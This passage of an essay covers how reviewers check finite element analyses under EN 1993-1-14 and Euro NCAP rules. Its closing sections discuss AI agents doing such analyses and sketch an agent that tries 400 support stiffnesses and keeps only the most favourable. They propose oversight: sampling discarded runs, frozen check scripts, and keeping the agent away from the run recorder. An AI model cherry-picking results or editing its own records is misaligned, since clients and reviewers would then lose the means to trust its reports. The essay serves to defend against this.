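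The Eurocodes now include a part on designing steel structures by finite element analysis, EN 1993-1-14. DIN's *Eurocode 3* (2025) lists the October 2025 edition. BSI's *Eurocode 3* (2025) describes it as a way to prepare for the new generation of Eurocodes, while the first generation still applies in the UK. Its drafters, Dunai, Kövesdi and colleagues, published an overview in August 2026, *Structural steel design assisted by finite element analysis*. They write that designers must check that the model solves its equations accurately and represents the real behaviour. For standard design cases, these checks "may be made based on previous experience on similar models", so a designer who keeps using similar models needs to do them only once.

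The code also requires the designer to prove that the model is suitable if the finite element analysis and a traditional calculation differ by more than 15 to 20 per cent on how much of the structure's capacity is in use. An error as large as the one in Sleipner A's concrete walls would trigger a rule like this, if somebody did the traditional calculation.

EN 1993-1-14 has post-processing rules for extrapolating stresses in fatigue checks. It lets designers neglect local stress concentrations in some strength checks, but never in checks for fatigue or fracture. Omitting a stress peak can therefore be acceptable in a report's strength checks but dangerous in its fatigue checks. Dunai and colleagues do not describe any duty to deliver input files, list failed runs or allow a rerun. The documentation clause in the draft, CEN's *Eurocode 3* (2023), took up at most one of more than 60 pages.

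The car safety programme Euro NCAP asks for simulation results before physical testing, which avoids some of the dispute over secret models. Its crash protection protocol, version 1.0.2 of December 2025, requires the carmaker to simulate a set of load cases with its own vehicle model. Euro NCAP must receive the results "no less than two weeks before the physical sled tests". A sled test subjects dummies in part of a car to the motion of a crash without destroying a whole vehicle. Euro NCAP issues a reference number only after approving the simulation data, and its data rules require a unique test number to be visible in every sled test. The carmaker therefore can't wait for the official test and then submit whichever simulation fits it best.

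The carmaker ran the sled tests itself under the far-side impact procedure of Euro NCAP (2023), so it could in principle have run one privately first. The current data folder for frontal impacts contains six simulations and two sled tests, so at least four simulations have no matching physical test.

Euro NCAP also does some of the post-processing itself. For far-side impacts, it calculates the agreement between simulation and test from data in a fixed format, according to *Data preparation for the Euro NCAP far-side ISO/TS 18571 rating calculation*. For simulations of crash avoidance, Euro NCAP (2025) requires that "no additional filtering shall be applied on the output data" and that the vehicle model stay the same in all simulations where applicable. In a July 2026 bulletin on simulated human bodies, Euro NCAP counts a vehicle model as validated only if the carmaker compared it with tests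 without changing its parameters after calibration.

These provisions cover the submitted load cases. The deadline alone doesn't show how many earlier simulations failed or gave worse results, but it makes extra runs less useful because the carmaker doesn't yet know the official test result. For a bridge that nobody can test to destruction, the reviewer can get a similar effect by waiting until the analyst delivers the model before choosing which seeds and load cases to rerun.

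### When an AI agent does the analysis

When an AI agent runs the simulations, software can record every run without taking up an engineer's time, which weakens one objection to keeping a full run history. But an agent can also make far more runs than anyone can read. At ten seconds per line, a reviewer would need about 14 hours to read a register of 5,000 runs, not counting the logs.

Sorting the runs by outcome helps, as long as the reviewer samples the discarded ones. Suppose the register lists 1,000 runs as input errors, but 20 stopped because the structure collapsed. Opening 50 logs at random gives a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20, and opening 150 raises that to 96 per cent. A second AI system could suggest further logs to open, but it shouldn't replace the random sample, given how much Luo and colleagues' AI auditor missed.

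The reviewer can also separate the agent's search from the final check. The agent explores freely and then freezes the model. A script that the agent can't edit then makes perhaps 30 planned runs, and the reviewer reads them all. But those runs use the assumptions chosen during the search. If the agent tried 400 support stiffnesses and kept the most favourable, all 30 runs would use it. The reviewer therefore also needs a summary of the search that shows each assumption the agent varied, the values it tried and the peak stress for each. For support stiffness, this could be a half-page plot of peak stress against stiffness.

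Some existing rules are hard to apply to agents because they assume a human analyst. NASA requires reports to state the analysts' "education, training, and experience". CEN (2020) includes competence criteria for whoever runs simulations under EN 16303, its standard for virtual crash tests of road restraint systems. For an agent, a reasonable equivalent would be the version of the underlying AI model, the agent's instructions and tools, and its results on problems with known answers.

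The draft of EN 1993-1-14 was written for "engineers who are experienced in the use of FE" (finite elements), and the published code accepts previous experience in place of repeated checks. This is sensible for a designer who has analysed similar beams for ten years. But if the company behind an agent replaces the underlying model, the new version may set up the same beam differently, so the client should treat it as a new designer and repeat the checks.

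The FDA's 2023 guidance doesn't apply to standalone AI models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. That exclusion depends on the kind of model, so the guidance presumably still covers a finite element model that an agent built, since it is based on physics.

In their 2026 overview, the drafters of EN 1993-1-14 list the integration of AI among the emerging fields in which they expect further standardisation, but they propose no rule for analyses that an agent carries out. A client can already write such a rule into the contract. The rule could require the supplier to register every agent session, including abandoned ones, to prevent the agent from accessing the recorder, and to name an engineer who is responsible for the report.
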